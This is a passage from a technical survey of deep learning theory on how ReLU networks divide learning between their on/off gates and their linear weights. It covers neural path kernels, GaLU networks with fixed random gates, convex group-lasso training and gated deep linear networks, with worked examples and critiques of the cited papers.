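Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) point out in *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality* that the product form doesn't depend on the order of its factors, a consequence the original paper left unstated. Suppose the gating network computes its gates as usual, but the value network uses the layer 3 gates in its first layer and the layer 1 gates in its third. Every path count stays the same, and so does the limiting kernel. In the worked network, P and Q would share 2 × 1 paths per coordinate instead of 1 × 2.

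The value network doesn't even need the input. If it receives a constant 1 in every coordinate, the factor x · x′ becomes the number of coordinates, and the gates still distinguish one example from another. The theory therefore predicts that neither change should do much harm, and the experiments in the 2021 paper support this. If the value network worked by building complex features from the input layer by layer, both changes should be damaging. The result applies only to the value network, since the gating network still has to process the actual input with its layers in the right order.

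Stacking the layers still matters because it multiplies the counts. If we instead joined all the gates into one long vector and took inner products, the counts would add. Q and R would then have a similarity of 1 because both switch on k₁, even though no path is active for both.

The 2021 paper also covers convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of its input. Global average pooling then averages each resulting feature over all positions. The theorem assumes a one-dimensional input of D coordinates whose ends join, so a window that runs past one end continues at the other.

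In such a network, a path and its shifted copies use the same weights and have the same path value. Lakshminarayanan and Singh bundle each set of D copies, one from each input coordinate, into a single entry of the path feature vector. That entry is the sum of the copies' input coordinates times their gates. Multiplying two such sums pairs every coordinate i of x with every coordinate i + r of x′. Grouping the pairs by their offset r gives, up to a constant,

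NPK(x, x′) = Σ over shifts r, Σ over coordinates i, of xᵢ × x′ᵢ₊ᵣ × Oᵢ(x, x′ shifted by r)

where Oᵢ counts the paths from coordinate i that are active for both x and the shifted x′. Shifting x′ by some further amount only changes the order of the terms, so the kernel stays the same. Lakshminarayanan and Singh call this rotational invariance, but it means a shift around the ring, not a turned picture. Li and colleagues had already shown an equivalent property for the NTK of ordinary convolutional networks, so the contribution here is to recover it from path counts. Many practical image networks fill in their borders with zeros instead of joining them, and for those the invariance is only approximate.

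If every gate were on for every input, Oᵢ would be a constant, and the double sum would reduce to that constant times (sum of the coordinates of x) × (sum of the coordinates of x′). It would depend on each picture only through its total brightness, so distinguishing two pictures with the same total brightness depends on the gates.

Skip connections turn the kernel into a sum. In a residual network, each choice of which blocks to include and which to bypass defines a plain sub-network. No two sub-networks share a path, so the whole network's path features are the concatenation of theirs, and its NPK is the sum of theirs. Applying the fixed-gate theorem to each sub-network separately shows that its NPK has a weight of L σ^(2(L−1)) in the limiting NTK, where L is its number of layers. For example, in the previous section we added a skip connection from h₁ to the output of the worked network.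 This creates one more path per coordinate that P and Q share, which raises their NPK from 8 to 12.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh use the sum to explain a finding by Veit and colleagues, who removed single layers from trained networks. Residual networks lost little accuracy, while VGG, which has no skip connections, lost much of its accuracy. Removing one block that can be bypassed deletes the half of the sub-networks in the sum that use it and leaves the other half unchanged. A plain network has only one product, with every layer as a factor, so removing any layer affects the whole product. The explanation is plausible but inexact, because the theorem assumes fixed gates and randomly initialized value weights, whereas removing a block from a trained network changes the input to every later layer and probably flips many gates there.

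### The objection about independence

Another NeurIPS reviewer of Lakshminarayanan and Singh's paper objected that the theorem describes a hypothetical setting. The reviewer found it rather obvious that active sub-networks matter, since a ReLU network would be linear without them. The theorem adds an exact account of how they matter, but this account requires the gates to be independent of the value weights, which they aren't in an ordinary ReLU network.

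*Deep Gated Networks* already explained the problem. A hidden unit in a later layer receives only non-negative inputs, so if it is on, its incoming weights can't all be negative. Knowing the gates therefore gives some information about the signs of the weights, so the step in the proof where different paths cancel on average no longer works.

The worked network with its original weights shows the effect. Q and R share no path, so by the theorem's formula their NTK should average zero, but here it is 3. Q and R reach k₁ by different routes, but both then use the weight from k₁ to the output. The outputs of k₁ are 3 for Q and 1 for R, so this weight contributes 3 × 1, and no other weight is active for both. In an ordinary ReLU network such a contribution can't be negative, because ReLU outputs are never negative. In a value network with independent weights, a unit that is on may well have a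 negative output, so positive and negative contributions average out.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh reply that the leading theory of deep networks already assumes very large width, where training barely changes the gates. They argue that treating the gates as fixed is therefore a mild assumption, and that drawing the value weights independently is a natural choice once the gates are fixed. They also tested whether this choice matters by training two versions of a deep gated network with frozen random gates. The value weights started as a copy of the gating weights in one version, as in an ordinary ReLU network, and were drawn independently in the other. Over six combinations of data, architecture and optimizer, the average test accuracies of the two versions differed by at most half a percentage point. The reviewer was satisfied and raised the paper's score.

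The argument from width justifies the fixed gates but not the independence. A network with one hidden layer is enough to show that the gap between the two kernels survives at infinite width. Take two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, and Gaussian starting weights with variance 2/w in both layers. With independent value weights, the NTK tends to

2 cos θ (1 − θ/π)

In the ordinary ReLU network, the NTK tends to the same expression plus (sin θ)/π. The extra term comes from the output weights, which multiply non-negative numbers. For inputs at right angles, the limit is 0 without this term and about 0.32 with it, while both limits are 2 for an input with itself. So the NTK of an ordinary wide ReLU network is not a multiple of the NPK.

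The experiment is the stronger part of the reply, because a value network that starts as a copy of its gating network has exactly the NTK of the ordinary ReLU network at the start of training. Its near-identical accuracy suggests that the additional terms matter little for classifying digits and small photographs, though they may matter more for training speed. In *Deep Gated Networks*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained networks 100 units wide to fit random labels on 100 random points in the plane. The network with separate gates trained faster than the ordinary one. They attributed the difference to inner products between different active paths, which don't vanish in the ordinary network. The ordinary network's gates could also change during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these inner products.

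The reply is also in tension with the broader claim about learned gates. The gates of very wide networks contain almost nothing learned, so Lakshminarayanan and Singh can make that claim only for networks of ordinary width, where the argument from width gives no support.

For such networks, the theorem applies once the trained gates are copied and frozen and new value weights are drawn at random. The new weights are independent of the gates by construction, and repeating the gates provides the required width. The theorem then describes a new learner that inherits the gates, not how the original network acquired them. It also doesn't imply that trained gates lead to better predictions than random ones, because the formula is the same for both and only the path counts differ. For evidence that trained gates are better, Lakshminarayanan and Singh rely on retraining experiments, in which new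 weights trained on copied gates came close to the original network's accuracy.

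## The view that the linear weights do most of the work

Suppose a network's gating weights are drawn at random before training and never changed. The gates still respond to the input, but they contain no information about the labels, so anything the network learns about the labels must be in its linear weights. In 2019, Fiat and colleagues showed that such a network with one hidden layer can memorize data with close to the smallest possible number of units. It also did almost as well as an ordinary ReLU network on several simple tasks. These results are the strongest argument that training mostly needs to learn the linear weights.

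### A unit with separate weights for its gate

A GaLU unit (for "gated linear unit") has a gate vector u and a vector of linear weights w, and outputs

g(x) = 1{u·x ≥ 0} × (w·x)

When u = w, a GaLU unit is an ordinary ReLU unit, so a GaLU network can compute anything that a ReLU network of the same size can. Unlike a ReLU unit, a GaLU unit can also output negative numbers. For example, with u = (1, −1) and w = (−2, 1), the input (3, 1) gives u·x = 2, so the gate is on and the unit outputs w·x = −5.

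Gradient descent can't train u, because u affects the output only through the gate, whose derivative is zero except at the jump. Fiat and colleagues therefore draw each u from a Gaussian distribution and keep it fixed.

This simplifies a network with one hidden layer. Each unit's output weight multiplies only that unit's linear weights, so the two can merge into a single vector. The network's output is then a weighted sum of the entries in k gated copies of the input, with coefficients that are the same for every input. Each copy equals x if the unit's gate is on and zero otherwise. If three units have the gates 1, 0 and 1 for the input (3, 1), the features are (3, 1, 0, 0, 3, 1). Training doesn't change these features, so finding the best coefficients is linear regression with kd features, where d is the number of input coordinates. The squared error is convex, so every local minimum is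 a global one.

If the output weights remain separate, the problem is no longer convex. Fiat and colleagues cite a result on linear networks that implies gradient descent should still find an optimal solution.

### Memorizing data with few units

With m training examples, the features form a table with m rows and kd columns. If the rows are linearly independent, then for every set of labels, some choice of weights fits them exactly. Linear independence requires kd to be at least m, so the network needs at least m/d units.

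Fiat and colleagues prove that not many more are necessary. They assume that the examples are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere and that m lies between d and a constant times d². Then a number of units proportional to (m/d) × log m is enough to fit any labels with high probability, and gradient descent finds the fit. For 50,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, m/d is 50. The best earlier bound they cite for comparable networks grows as m²/d, which here is 2.5 million (both figures leave out constants and logarithms). The constant in the new proof is above 200, so the theorem shows how the required number of units grows but doesn't predict it exactly.

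For other data, the result requires the more general condition that the table of expected similarities between training examples has no zero eigenvalue. Duplicate examples violate this condition, as do the points x and 2x from the last section, because their gated copies are proportional for every choice of gates.

The theorem allows the labels to be random numbers, so it concerns fitting, not generalization. In an appendix, Fiat and colleagues study data for which random gates provably generalize too. The inputs form n tight clusters, and within each cluster the label is a different linear function of the input. If no gate's boundary cuts through a cluster, all its members have the same gate pattern. With enough random gates, the n patterns are linearly independent, so the linear weights can store a separate linear function for each cluster. The number of units needed depends on the number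 of clusters, not the number of examples.

However, the theorem requires extremely tight clusters. For ten clusters with random centres in about 500 dimensions, it needs roughly 4,400 units and a cluster radius of about 10⁻⁸ to hold with 96% probability.

### The kernel of random gates

For two inputs of length 1 with inner product c, the average similarity that random gates produce is

κ = (1/2 − arccos(c)/(2π)) × c

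This is the neural path kernel of a network with one hidden layer, averaged over random gates and divided by the number of units. Each path passes through a single hidden unit, so the number of shared active paths per coordinate is the number of units that are on for both inputs. The factor in brackets is the expected share of such units, which the introduction gave as (1 − θ/π)/2, with θ = arccos(c).

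For c = 0.5, the angle between the two inputs is 60 degrees. On average, a third of the units are on for both inputs, a third are off for both, and a third are on for only one. The kernel is 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/6, compared with 1/2 for an input with itself.

With random gates, the expected overlap between the sets of units that two inputs switch on depends only on the angle between the inputs. If two photographs are 60 degrees apart, about a third of the units switch on for both, whether or not they show the same kind of object. Training the gates could increase the overlap for inputs with the same label and reduce it for others, whereas a network with random gates has to separate inputs with different labels using its linear weights alone.

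Fiat and colleagues prove a generalization bound that applies when the correct labels come from a function this kernel can represent. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m and grows with the square of the function's norm, which measures how poorly the function suits the kernel. The bound is therefore informative only if the angles between inputs already predict their labels well. It also requires a network width that grows much faster than m/d.

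### Competing with ReLU networks that stay near their start

Another theorem compares random gates directly with ReLU networks. Both networks start from the same Gaussian vectors, one per hidden unit. The ReLU network may move each vector by a distance of at most ε. The GaLU network keeps the starting vectors as gates and may use any linear weights. For inputs of length 1 and a sufficiently wide layer, Fiat and colleagues prove that with high probability

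best GaLU loss ≤ best nearby ReLU loss + L × B × √(5√(3d) ε / √(2π))

Here L is an upper bound on how steeply the loss changes with the output, and B is the length of the longest vector obtained by multiplying a ReLU unit's final weight vector by its output weight.

The proof uses a GaLU network whose linear weights are the final weights of the ReLU network. The two networks then differ only through gates that flipped while the ReLU weights moved. Few gates flip when ε is small, by the same reasoning Du and colleagues used for very wide layers. The best GaLU network is at least as good as this one.

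The argument therefore depends on ε being small. If few gates have flipped, the ReLU network's own gates are still almost random, so it isn't surprising that random gates can replace them. The bound is also useful only with a very small ε and a very wide network. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784 and the starting vectors have a length of about 28. If L and the output weights are 1, the extra term falls below 0.1 only when ε is below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the theorem then requires roughly 10¹⁵ hidden units. The true gap is probably much smaller than the bound, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a ReLU network that moves far enough to change many gates, as ordinary networks usually do.

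Fiat and colleagues also conclude that much of the theory of wide ReLU networks was, in a sense, already a theory of GaLU networks, because it assumes that weights stay near their starting values.

They also prove that if the first gradient is close to zero for one kind of network, so that training fails at the very start, it is close to zero for the other as well. With the hinge loss, max(1 − y f(x), 0), and outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient doesn't depend on the size of the output. The first gradient for a ReLU unit's weights is therefore identical to that for the linear weights of a GaLU unit with the same gate.

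### The experiments of 2019

Fiat and colleagues used the optimizer Adam to train GaLU and ReLU networks to memorize random inputs and labels. Both kinds of network needed about m/d units to do this. With fewer units, the GaLU network's loss was close to the theoretical value of 1 − kd/m, where a loss of 1 corresponds to always answering zero. The ReLU network did better, but its loss stayed above 1 − 2kd/m, so on this task learning the gates helped no more than doubling the number of units in the GaLU network would.

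Gates that reflect structure in the labels can't help on this task, because random labels have none. On 100-dimensional data that a single plane can separate, both networks were very accurate, but the ReLU network was visibly better. It was also slightly better on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Both networks scored at chance on the parity task, in which the label depends on whether the number of −1s among 100 inputs is even.

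These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the benchmarks were easy even in 2019. The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer and a single output number. Fiat and colleagues don't claim that GaLU and ReLU networks are equivalent, and they don't recommend GaLU for practical use. They expect that on some problems, sharing one vector between the gate and the linear value moves training in a better direction. Lakshminarayanan and Singh later found that fixed random gates reduced the accuracy of deep networks on CIFAR-10 photographs.

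The experiments also do not establish the broader view. If a GaLU network does nearly as well as a ReLU network, learned gates are nearly dispensable for that task. But the ReLU network did learn its gates, and it may depend on them even if another network does not need them.

### Selecting gates without changing them

Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022), in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, turned fixed gates into a practical training method. They add weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of all weights. Suppose a unit has linear weights w and output weight a, and let v = aw. Many pairs of a and w give the same v, and the penalty is smallest when |a| equals the length of w. Half the sum of the squared weights is then exactly the length of v, so training with weight decay amounts to

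minimize: loss + λ × (‖v₁‖ + … + ‖v_k‖)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. This is a convex problem known as the group lasso. It tends to set the whole vector v to zero for many units, and the gates of those units then have no effect on the output.

The distinction between learning gates and learning weights is not always clear. Each unit has a pattern of on and off states across the n training examples. A flat boundary can divide n points in only finitely many ways, so the number of possible patterns is finite. If a network had a unit with a fixed gate for every possible pattern, its gates would include any that a ReLU network could learn for those examples. Training would not change any gate, but it would use the labels to select the useful ones by giving them non-zero weights.

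The complete list is usually far too long to use. For 1,000 points in 10 dimensions, there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible records. Mishkin and colleagues therefore sample gate vectors from a Gaussian distribution, as in a GaLU network.

Mishkin and colleagues also show how to convert the result into a ReLU network. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0), and a fixed-gate unit has gate vector (1, 0) and linear weights (0, 1). It outputs 1, −1 and 0. Two ReLU units with weights (2, 1) and (2, 0) are on for the same inputs as this unit, and the first unit's output minus the second's is also 1, −1 and 0. Mishkin and colleagues prove that, without weight decay and with enough suitable gates, the best fixed-gate network fits the training data as well as the best ReLU network. With weight decay the match is only approximate, because the conversion can increase the penalty.

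This equivalence applies only to the training data. For the new input (1, −3), the fixed-gate unit in the example returns −3, while the pair of ReLU units returns −2.

Mishkin and colleagues conclude from tests on 20 small datasets that the convex method generalizes about as well as ordinary training. In their results, when both networks were trained with Adam, the ordinary ReLU network, which learns its gates, had the higher median test accuracy on 14 datasets and the fixed-gate network on 5, with one tie. Convex training helped the fixed-gate network somewhat, but Adam-trained ReLU networks were ahead of it on 12 datasets and behind on 4. Most of the differences were a few percentage points.

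On CIFAR-10, a fixed-gate network with one hidden layer reached 56.4% test accuracy with convex training and 50.1% with Adam. Since the gates were fixed in both cases, the difference reflects the training method and not the value of learning gates.

In *Fixing the NTK*, Dwaraknath, Ergen and Pilanci (2023) examined how much it helps to select gates using the labels. They proved that, on the training data, the random-gate kernel is a weighted average of simpler kernels, one for each possible on/off record. Each kernel's weight is the probability that a random gate vector produces its record, which depends on the inputs but not on the labels. The group lasso instead uses the labels to choose the weights, so it can't do worse on its training objective. Its test accuracy was higher than the random-gate kernel's on 19 of 33 small datasets, lower on 7 and the same on 7. Neither method moves any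 gates, so the gain probably comes from choosing which ones to use.

*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, by Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025), builds on the same idea. It assumes that the labels come from an unknown ReLU network in which most weights are zero. If the fixed gates include every record that such weights can produce, finding the unknown weights becomes a linear problem. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci prove that a simple algorithm then recovers them with high probability. At each step, the algorithm follows the gradient and sets all but the largest weights to zero. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, one hidden layer and a single output.

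In their experiments, Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci started with far fewer random gates and updated them during training. They credit these updates for the smaller networks' good performance, which suggests that a small number of random gates isn't always enough. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses randomly sampled on/off records for preference learning, where a model learns from judgements about which of two outputs is better.

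### Frozen gates and support vector machines

The group lasso can also arise without an explicit penalty. Lippl, Abbott and Chung (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks*, studied ReLU networks with frozen gates on two-class tasks with labels −1 and 1. Once such a network classifies all training examples correctly, training can keep reducing the usual losses by making the weights larger. The weights then grow without limit, while their direction can converge.

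For a plain linear classifier, Soudry and colleagues had shown that this direction is that of a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Equivalently, it uses the shortest weight vector β for which y(β·x) is at least 1 on every example. For a frozen-gate network with one hidden layer, Lippl and colleagues derive the corresponding problem:

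minimize ‖v₁‖ + … + ‖v_k‖, subject to y f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

Each v is again a unit's linear weights times its output weight. Gradient descent therefore tends to use few gates, and the boundary between the classes bends only where it crosses the boundary of a gate in use. The result assumes that the loss approaches zero and that the direction of the weights converges. It guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the true minimum.

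Lippl and colleagues then compared this SVM with ordinary ReLU networks of 10 to 100 hidden units on distinguishing the digits 0–4 from 5–9, after training on at most 2,000 images. With random gates, the SVM's accuracy correlated with that of the matching ReLU network, but the two classified a substantial share of the images differently. With gates copied from the trained ReLU network, the SVM was more accurate at every width and classified more images the same way as the network. The learning method and the number of weights were the same in both cases, so this is fairly direct evidence that random gates are worse than learned ones, even in a shallow network on an easy task.

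The SVM with copied gates still differed in accuracy from the ReLU network, and the difference grew with width. An ordinary SVM trained on the outputs of the network's hidden units did better than both. It used the learned first-layer weights as well as the learned gates, so those weights seem to contain useful information that a new learner couldn't recover from the gates and a small training set. But this SVM also had far fewer parameters to fit, which is an advantage with so few images. Lippl and colleagues suggest that the network and the SVM with copied gates differ because ordinary training stops after a finite time, or because the network learns its gates and weights together.

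A network with fixed gates can follow ordinary training much more closely if the gates suit the task. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) defines a gated linear network whose gates are fixed from the start and whose output matches that of a ReLU network on every example throughout training. One of its gated networks has a pathway that is on only for positive examples and another that is on only for negative ones. These gates already encode a distinction the task requires, which random gates would do only by chance.

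Gates can also become fixed after ordinary learning. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) concerns networks that start to generalize long after they have fitted their training data. As long as no gate flips on a training example, the network applies a fixed pattern of gates to it. If the earlier layers' weights also stay fixed, training the last layer is exactly logistic regression, a standard linear method for classification. All the learning during such a period takes place in the linear weights, but earlier training has already shaped the features and gates.

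## The view that gates and values are learned together

The arguments for the third view, that neither the gates nor the linear weights alone hold the learned information, come from researchers with different aims. Lakshminarayanan and Singh supplied some of these arguments, although they favour the view that the information lies in the gates.

One argument starts from a NeurIPS reviewer's question to Lakshminarayanan and Singh about whether learning path features is just ordinary feature learning measured differently. The reviewer expected either kind of learning to close the performance gap between infinitely wide networks, whose features are fixed, and ordinary networks.

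The paper answers by comparing networks with random gates and networks with learned gates against the exact kernel of an infinitely wide network, which learns no features of either kind. On CIFAR-10, only the networks with learned gates did better than the kernel. The networks with random gates did worse, even though they learn hidden features. The reviewer concluded that the difference between finite and infinitely wide networks "cannot solely be attributed to standard feature learning".

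This shows that feature learning isn't enough when the gates are poor, but not that gates can be learned without feature learning. Gates in later layers depend on the features earlier layers learn, and the copied gates came from a network whose features and gates were trained together.

### How much of the gradient goes through the gates

Suppose a unit has weights (2, −1) and no bias. Its pre-activation is 5 for the input (3, 1) and 1 for the input (2, 3), so it is on for both. If its output for (3, 1) is too high, a gradient step might subtract 0.2 × (3, 1) from the weights, changing them to (1.4, −1.2). This lowers the unit's output value for (3, 1) to 3, as intended, but it also lowers the pre-activation for (2, 3) to −0.8, which turns the gate off for that input.

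The gradient doesn't register this side effect, because the derivative of a hard gate is zero. For their analysis, Lakshminarayanan and Singh therefore replace the hard gate with a soft one,

G(q) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βq))

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and becomes steeper as β increases. The output is still the inner product of the path features φ and the path values v. The product rule then gives, for any weight θ,

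∂f/∂θ = (∂φ/∂θ) · v + φ · (∂v/∂θ)

The first term comes from changes in the path features and the second from changes in the path values.

For a single unit with output qG(q), the gradient with respect to its weights is the input x multiplied by

G(q) + βqG(q)(1 − G(q))

Here G(q) is the value part and the rest is the gate part. With β = 4, the two parts are 0.88 and 0.21 at q = 0.5. At q = 5, the value part is almost 1 and the gate part is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The gate part never exceeds about 0.22 in size, whatever β is, because the gate is steep only where q is close to zero. As β grows, the gate part becomes concentrated in a narrower band around the boundary.

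To measure the two influences separately, Lakshminarayanan and Singh used a deep gated network in which both the gating network and the value network train. Soft gates let the gradient reach the gating weights. Since the two networks share no weights, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a sum of two parts, one from each network, and the errors e on the training examples follow

de/dt = −(K_value + K_gate) e

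In an ordinary network, each weight's gradient contains both a gate term and a value term. The kernel multiplies the gradients for two inputs, so it also contains products of a gate term with a value term and doesn't divide neatly into a gate part and a value part.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh computed both parts for 100 MNIST images, ten of each digit. They compared the two parts by the sum of the diagonal entries and by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. By both measures, the two parts were on the same scale. They suggest that this "perhaps" makes both equally important for good generalization.

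The measurement doesn't establish that suggestion. The size of a kernel determines how strongly gradient steps move the outputs, and a large kernel can speed up fitting without improving accuracy on new images. The balance between gate and value learning also depends on β. For a unit with linear value a and a separate gate vector, the gradient at the gate's boundary is βa/4 times the input for the gate vector and half the input for the linear weights, so doubling β doubles only the gate gradient. But in an ordinary ReLU unit, the linear value is close to zero wherever the gate is about to flip. The measurement therefore shows that gates and values can learn at comparable rates when they have separate weights, but it doesn't give the balance for a ReLU network.

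### Gated deep linear networks

Even fixed gates affect how the weights change during training. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) worked out this effect for gated deep linear networks in *The Neural Race Reduction*. They wanted to understand how a network's architecture influences what it learns, and did not set out to locate information in a ReLU network.

Such a network consists of layers joined by weight matrices, with gates that can switch off whole layers or connections. The dataset specifies the gates for each example, and training doesn't change them. A pathway is a route from an input layer to an output layer. Unlike the paths in earlier sections, it passes through whole layers, so its weight is a product of matrices. For each example, the pathways that are on form a linear network. The whole network can still compute non-linear functions because different examples can use different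 pathways.

Each pathway's training depends on the correlations between inputs and desired outputs over the examples for which it is on, and on the correlations among the inputs for which two given pathways are both on. The gates enter the training equations only through these correlations, so each pathway in effect trains on its own version of the dataset.

The next step uses the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into modes. Each mode links one input pattern to one output pattern, and its singular value gives the strength of the link. Saxe and colleagues assume that all the correlation tables share the same patterns and that the weights line up with them at the start. The modes then grow independently, according to

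τ dB_e/dt = Σ over pathways p through e of B_(p∖e) × [S(p) − Σ over pathways j ending where p ends of B_j D(j, p)]

Here B_e holds the mode strengths of the weight matrix on connection e, and B_(p∖e) is the product of the strengths on the rest of pathway p. B_j is the product of the strengths along all of pathway j. S(p) holds the singular values of the input-output correlations, D(j, p) holds those of the input correlations, and τ sets the time scale. The term in brackets is the part of the task that the network hasn't yet learned.

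With one pathway and two weight matrices that start equally strong, let a be the product of their strengths for one mode. The equation becomes

τ da/dt = 2a(s − ra)

where s and r are that mode's entries in S and D. At first a grows slowly because it is itself small. It then rises quickly and levels off at s/r. If it starts at a thousandth of its final size, it reaches half of that size after about 3.5τ/s, so doubling s halves the wait.

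Sharing speeds up learning in two ways. First, S(p) averages over the whole dataset and counts an example as zero when the pathway is off, so a pathway that is on for more examples tends to have larger singular values, provided that what it should learn is consistent across those examples. Second, a weight matrix used by more pathways has more terms in its sum.

Saxe and colleagues test this on a routing task with seven groups of inputs and seven groups of outputs. Each example uses one input group and one output group, and the network has to ignore the other inputs. All signals pass through the same middle matrix. If training pairs each input group with four output groups, the middle matrix belongs to 28 trained pathways, while each input or output matrix belongs to four. The middle matrix learned faster, and its singular values grew to about √7 times those of the other matrices. The trained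 network also gave correct outputs for pairs of groups that it had never seen together.

Saxe and colleagues describe the solution as a division of labour in which the gates represent where signals go and the units' activity represents what the input was. Gates that gave each pair of groups a separate pathway would fit the training data equally well, but nothing learned for one pair would help with another. When Saxe and colleagues kept the original gates but used much larger initial weights, the network fitted the trained pairs but failed on the new ones, so the gates alone can't determine what the network learns.

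A similar pattern appeared on 1,600 related tasks made by transforming the inputs and outputs of CIFAR-10. Once training covered roughly 40% of the pairs of input and output transformations, networks performed about as well on untrained pairs as on trained ones, but again only when the starting weights were small.

### Matching a ReLU network

*Make Haste Slowly* applies this theory to ReLU networks. A gated linear network can match any ReLU network by copying all of its gates at every moment, but this copy is as hard to understand as the original. A match is useful when it has only a few pathways, each representing a group of units that switch on for the same examples.

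An adapted XOR task shows how this works. In its four examples, the first two coordinates are each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal, so no linear classifier can separate the classes using them alone. The third coordinate is Δ times the label, so a linear classifier could use it to solve the task for any Δ above zero.

*Make Haste Slowly* compares two ways to gate the network:

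| Pathways | Singular value | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, one per label | Δ/2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Four, one per example | √(2 + Δ²)/4 | 0.375 | 0.61 |

With one pathway per label, the first two coordinates cancel when we average the examples, and only the third helps. With one pathway per example, all three coordinates help, but each pathway is on for only a quarter of the data. A larger singular value means faster learning, so the four-pathway network is faster at Δ = 0.5 and the two-pathway network at Δ = 2. The two are equal when

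Δ/2 = √(2 + Δ²)/4, which gives Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82

In simulations, the loss of a ReLU network with 128 hidden units closely followed the predicted curve of whichever gated network was faster. The time the ReLU network took to reach a loss of 0.2 also switched from one prediction to the other near Δ = 0.82. Below that point, it learned a non-linear boundary even though a linear one would have worked. The speed at which linear weights can learn under different gates therefore seems to influence which gates a ReLU network ends up with. This is good evidence that gates and weights develop together, at least on a task with four examples.

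### Units that serve several contexts

A larger task in *Make Haste Slowly* has eight items, each of which appears in three contexts. The network has to output each item's properties. Some are the same in every context, and the others apply in only one.

With three contexts, a gated network with four pathways matched the ReLU network's loss throughout training. One pathway was always on and learned the average output. Each of the other three was on in two contexts. No unit in the ReLU network was specific to one context. The units showed what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, which means that they responded to combinations of conditions. With four and five contexts, each context-dependent pathway was again off in just one context.

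The theory explains this by learning speed, since a pathway that is on in two contexts learns from twice as many examples as a pathway that is on in one. But each of these pathways also produces outputs that are wrong in the current context, and the other pathways have to cancel them. The correct answer therefore depends on the balance among the weights as well as on the gates, and you can't tell which context an example came from just by knowing that one of these pathways is on.

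*Make Haste Slowly* also offers a proof that no other gated network would produce the same loss curve, apart from trivial rearrangements. Part of it concerns which gates a unit can have. Suppose a unit's weights are a and b for two items and c and d for two contexts. To be on for only two of the four combinations, item 2 in context 1 and item 1 in context 2, it would need

b + c > 0 and a + d > 0, but a + c ≤ 0 and b + d ≤ 0

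This is impossible, because each pair of sums adds up to a + b + c + d. *Make Haste Slowly* attributes this limit to one weight vector setting both the gate and the value. However, the argument depends only on the gate's boundary, so a GaLU unit with a separate gate vector has the same limit.

Another step of the proof looks incomplete. It rules out gates that depend only on the item because no single linear map from contexts to outputs solves the task. But a separate pathway for each item could learn its own map. The comparison leaves out such pathways, though they would probably learn slowly because each would be on for only three of the 24 examples. The final choice, between pathways that are on in one context and pathways that are on in two, also relies on a simulation. The close match between the curves is therefore more convincing than the claim that the match is unique.

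Adding a second hidden layer made the match less exact. All the units in the first hidden layer stayed on for every example, so that layer was effectively linear and the gating took place in the second. Training curves varied from run to run because the weights didn't always line up with the modes at the same time. Over 100 runs, the gated network reproduced the typical curve and the amount of variation, but the theory no longer gave one exact curve for every run.

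### Does this explain how gates are learned?

Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their equations contain no mechanism for selecting gates. They suggest that if several gating schemes are present in one large network, the one that shares the most structure will learn fastest and dominate. This explains how one existing scheme might prevail over others during training, but not how the schemes form.

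For the XOR task, the researchers proposed both gating schemes from the structure of the problem. Given those schemes, the theory could predict from the data, without training any ReLU network, the point at which they swap places. For harder tasks, *Make Haste Slowly* suggests an automatic search for gates. It trains a ReLU network several times and records at regular intervals which examples turn each unit on. K-means clustering then groups similar records, and the average of each group becomes the gate pattern of one pathway. On the task with three contexts, four clusters recovered the four pathways. With too few clusters, some averages lay between 0 and 1, so it was unclear whether those gates should be on or off.

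This search can describe a network's gates only after training has produced them. The simulations also start with tiny weights, typically about 0.00002 in the XOR task, so both networks initially have outputs close to zero and their losses match whatever their gates are. The ReLU network starts with random gates, while the gated network's gates are already arranged to suit the task. The ReLU network probably learns much of its gating before the loss falls noticeably, when matching loss curves give almost no information about the gates.

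Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied a network whose gates do change by gradient descent. Their interest was in how animals switch between tasks. The network has several weight matrices W_p, each with a gate c_p, and its output is the sum of c_p W_p x. The gates can take any value and don't depend on the input. The network alternates between tasks without being told which one it is on. For two tasks, its training reduces to

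τ_w dw_p/dt = c_p (y* − y)

τ_c dc_p/dt = w_p · (y* − y) − penalty term

Here w_p describes how strongly matrix p represents each task, y* is the desired output, and y is the actual output. Each gate controls how fast its weights learn, and those weights control how fast the gate changes.

Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), so each matrix is specialized for one task, and only the first gate is on. When the second task begins, the desired output changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the error is (−1, 1). The error pushes the first gate down and the second up. The second matrix doesn't change at first, because its gate is zero. If the gates change quickly, the first turns off and the second turns on before the first matrix loses much of what it has learned. But if both matrices start as (1, 0) with gates of one half, the error pushes both gates down equally, and both matrices have to relearn.

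Sandbrink and colleagues observed this cycle in simulations. In early blocks of training, the weights changed with every new task. Later, each matrix specialized, and the network switched between tasks mainly by changing its gates. The comparison network, which had no penalties on its gates and learned gates and weights at the same speed, never reached this later stage, so training gates and weights together was not enough to produce specialization.

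The penalties kept the gates from becoming negative and held their total size near 1. The gates' time constant was about 43 times shorter than the weights'. A ReLU gate has no parameters of its own, so it can't learn at its own speed. Any change that makes it flip sooner also changes the unit's value.

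## Do learned gates carry the task information? Retraining tests

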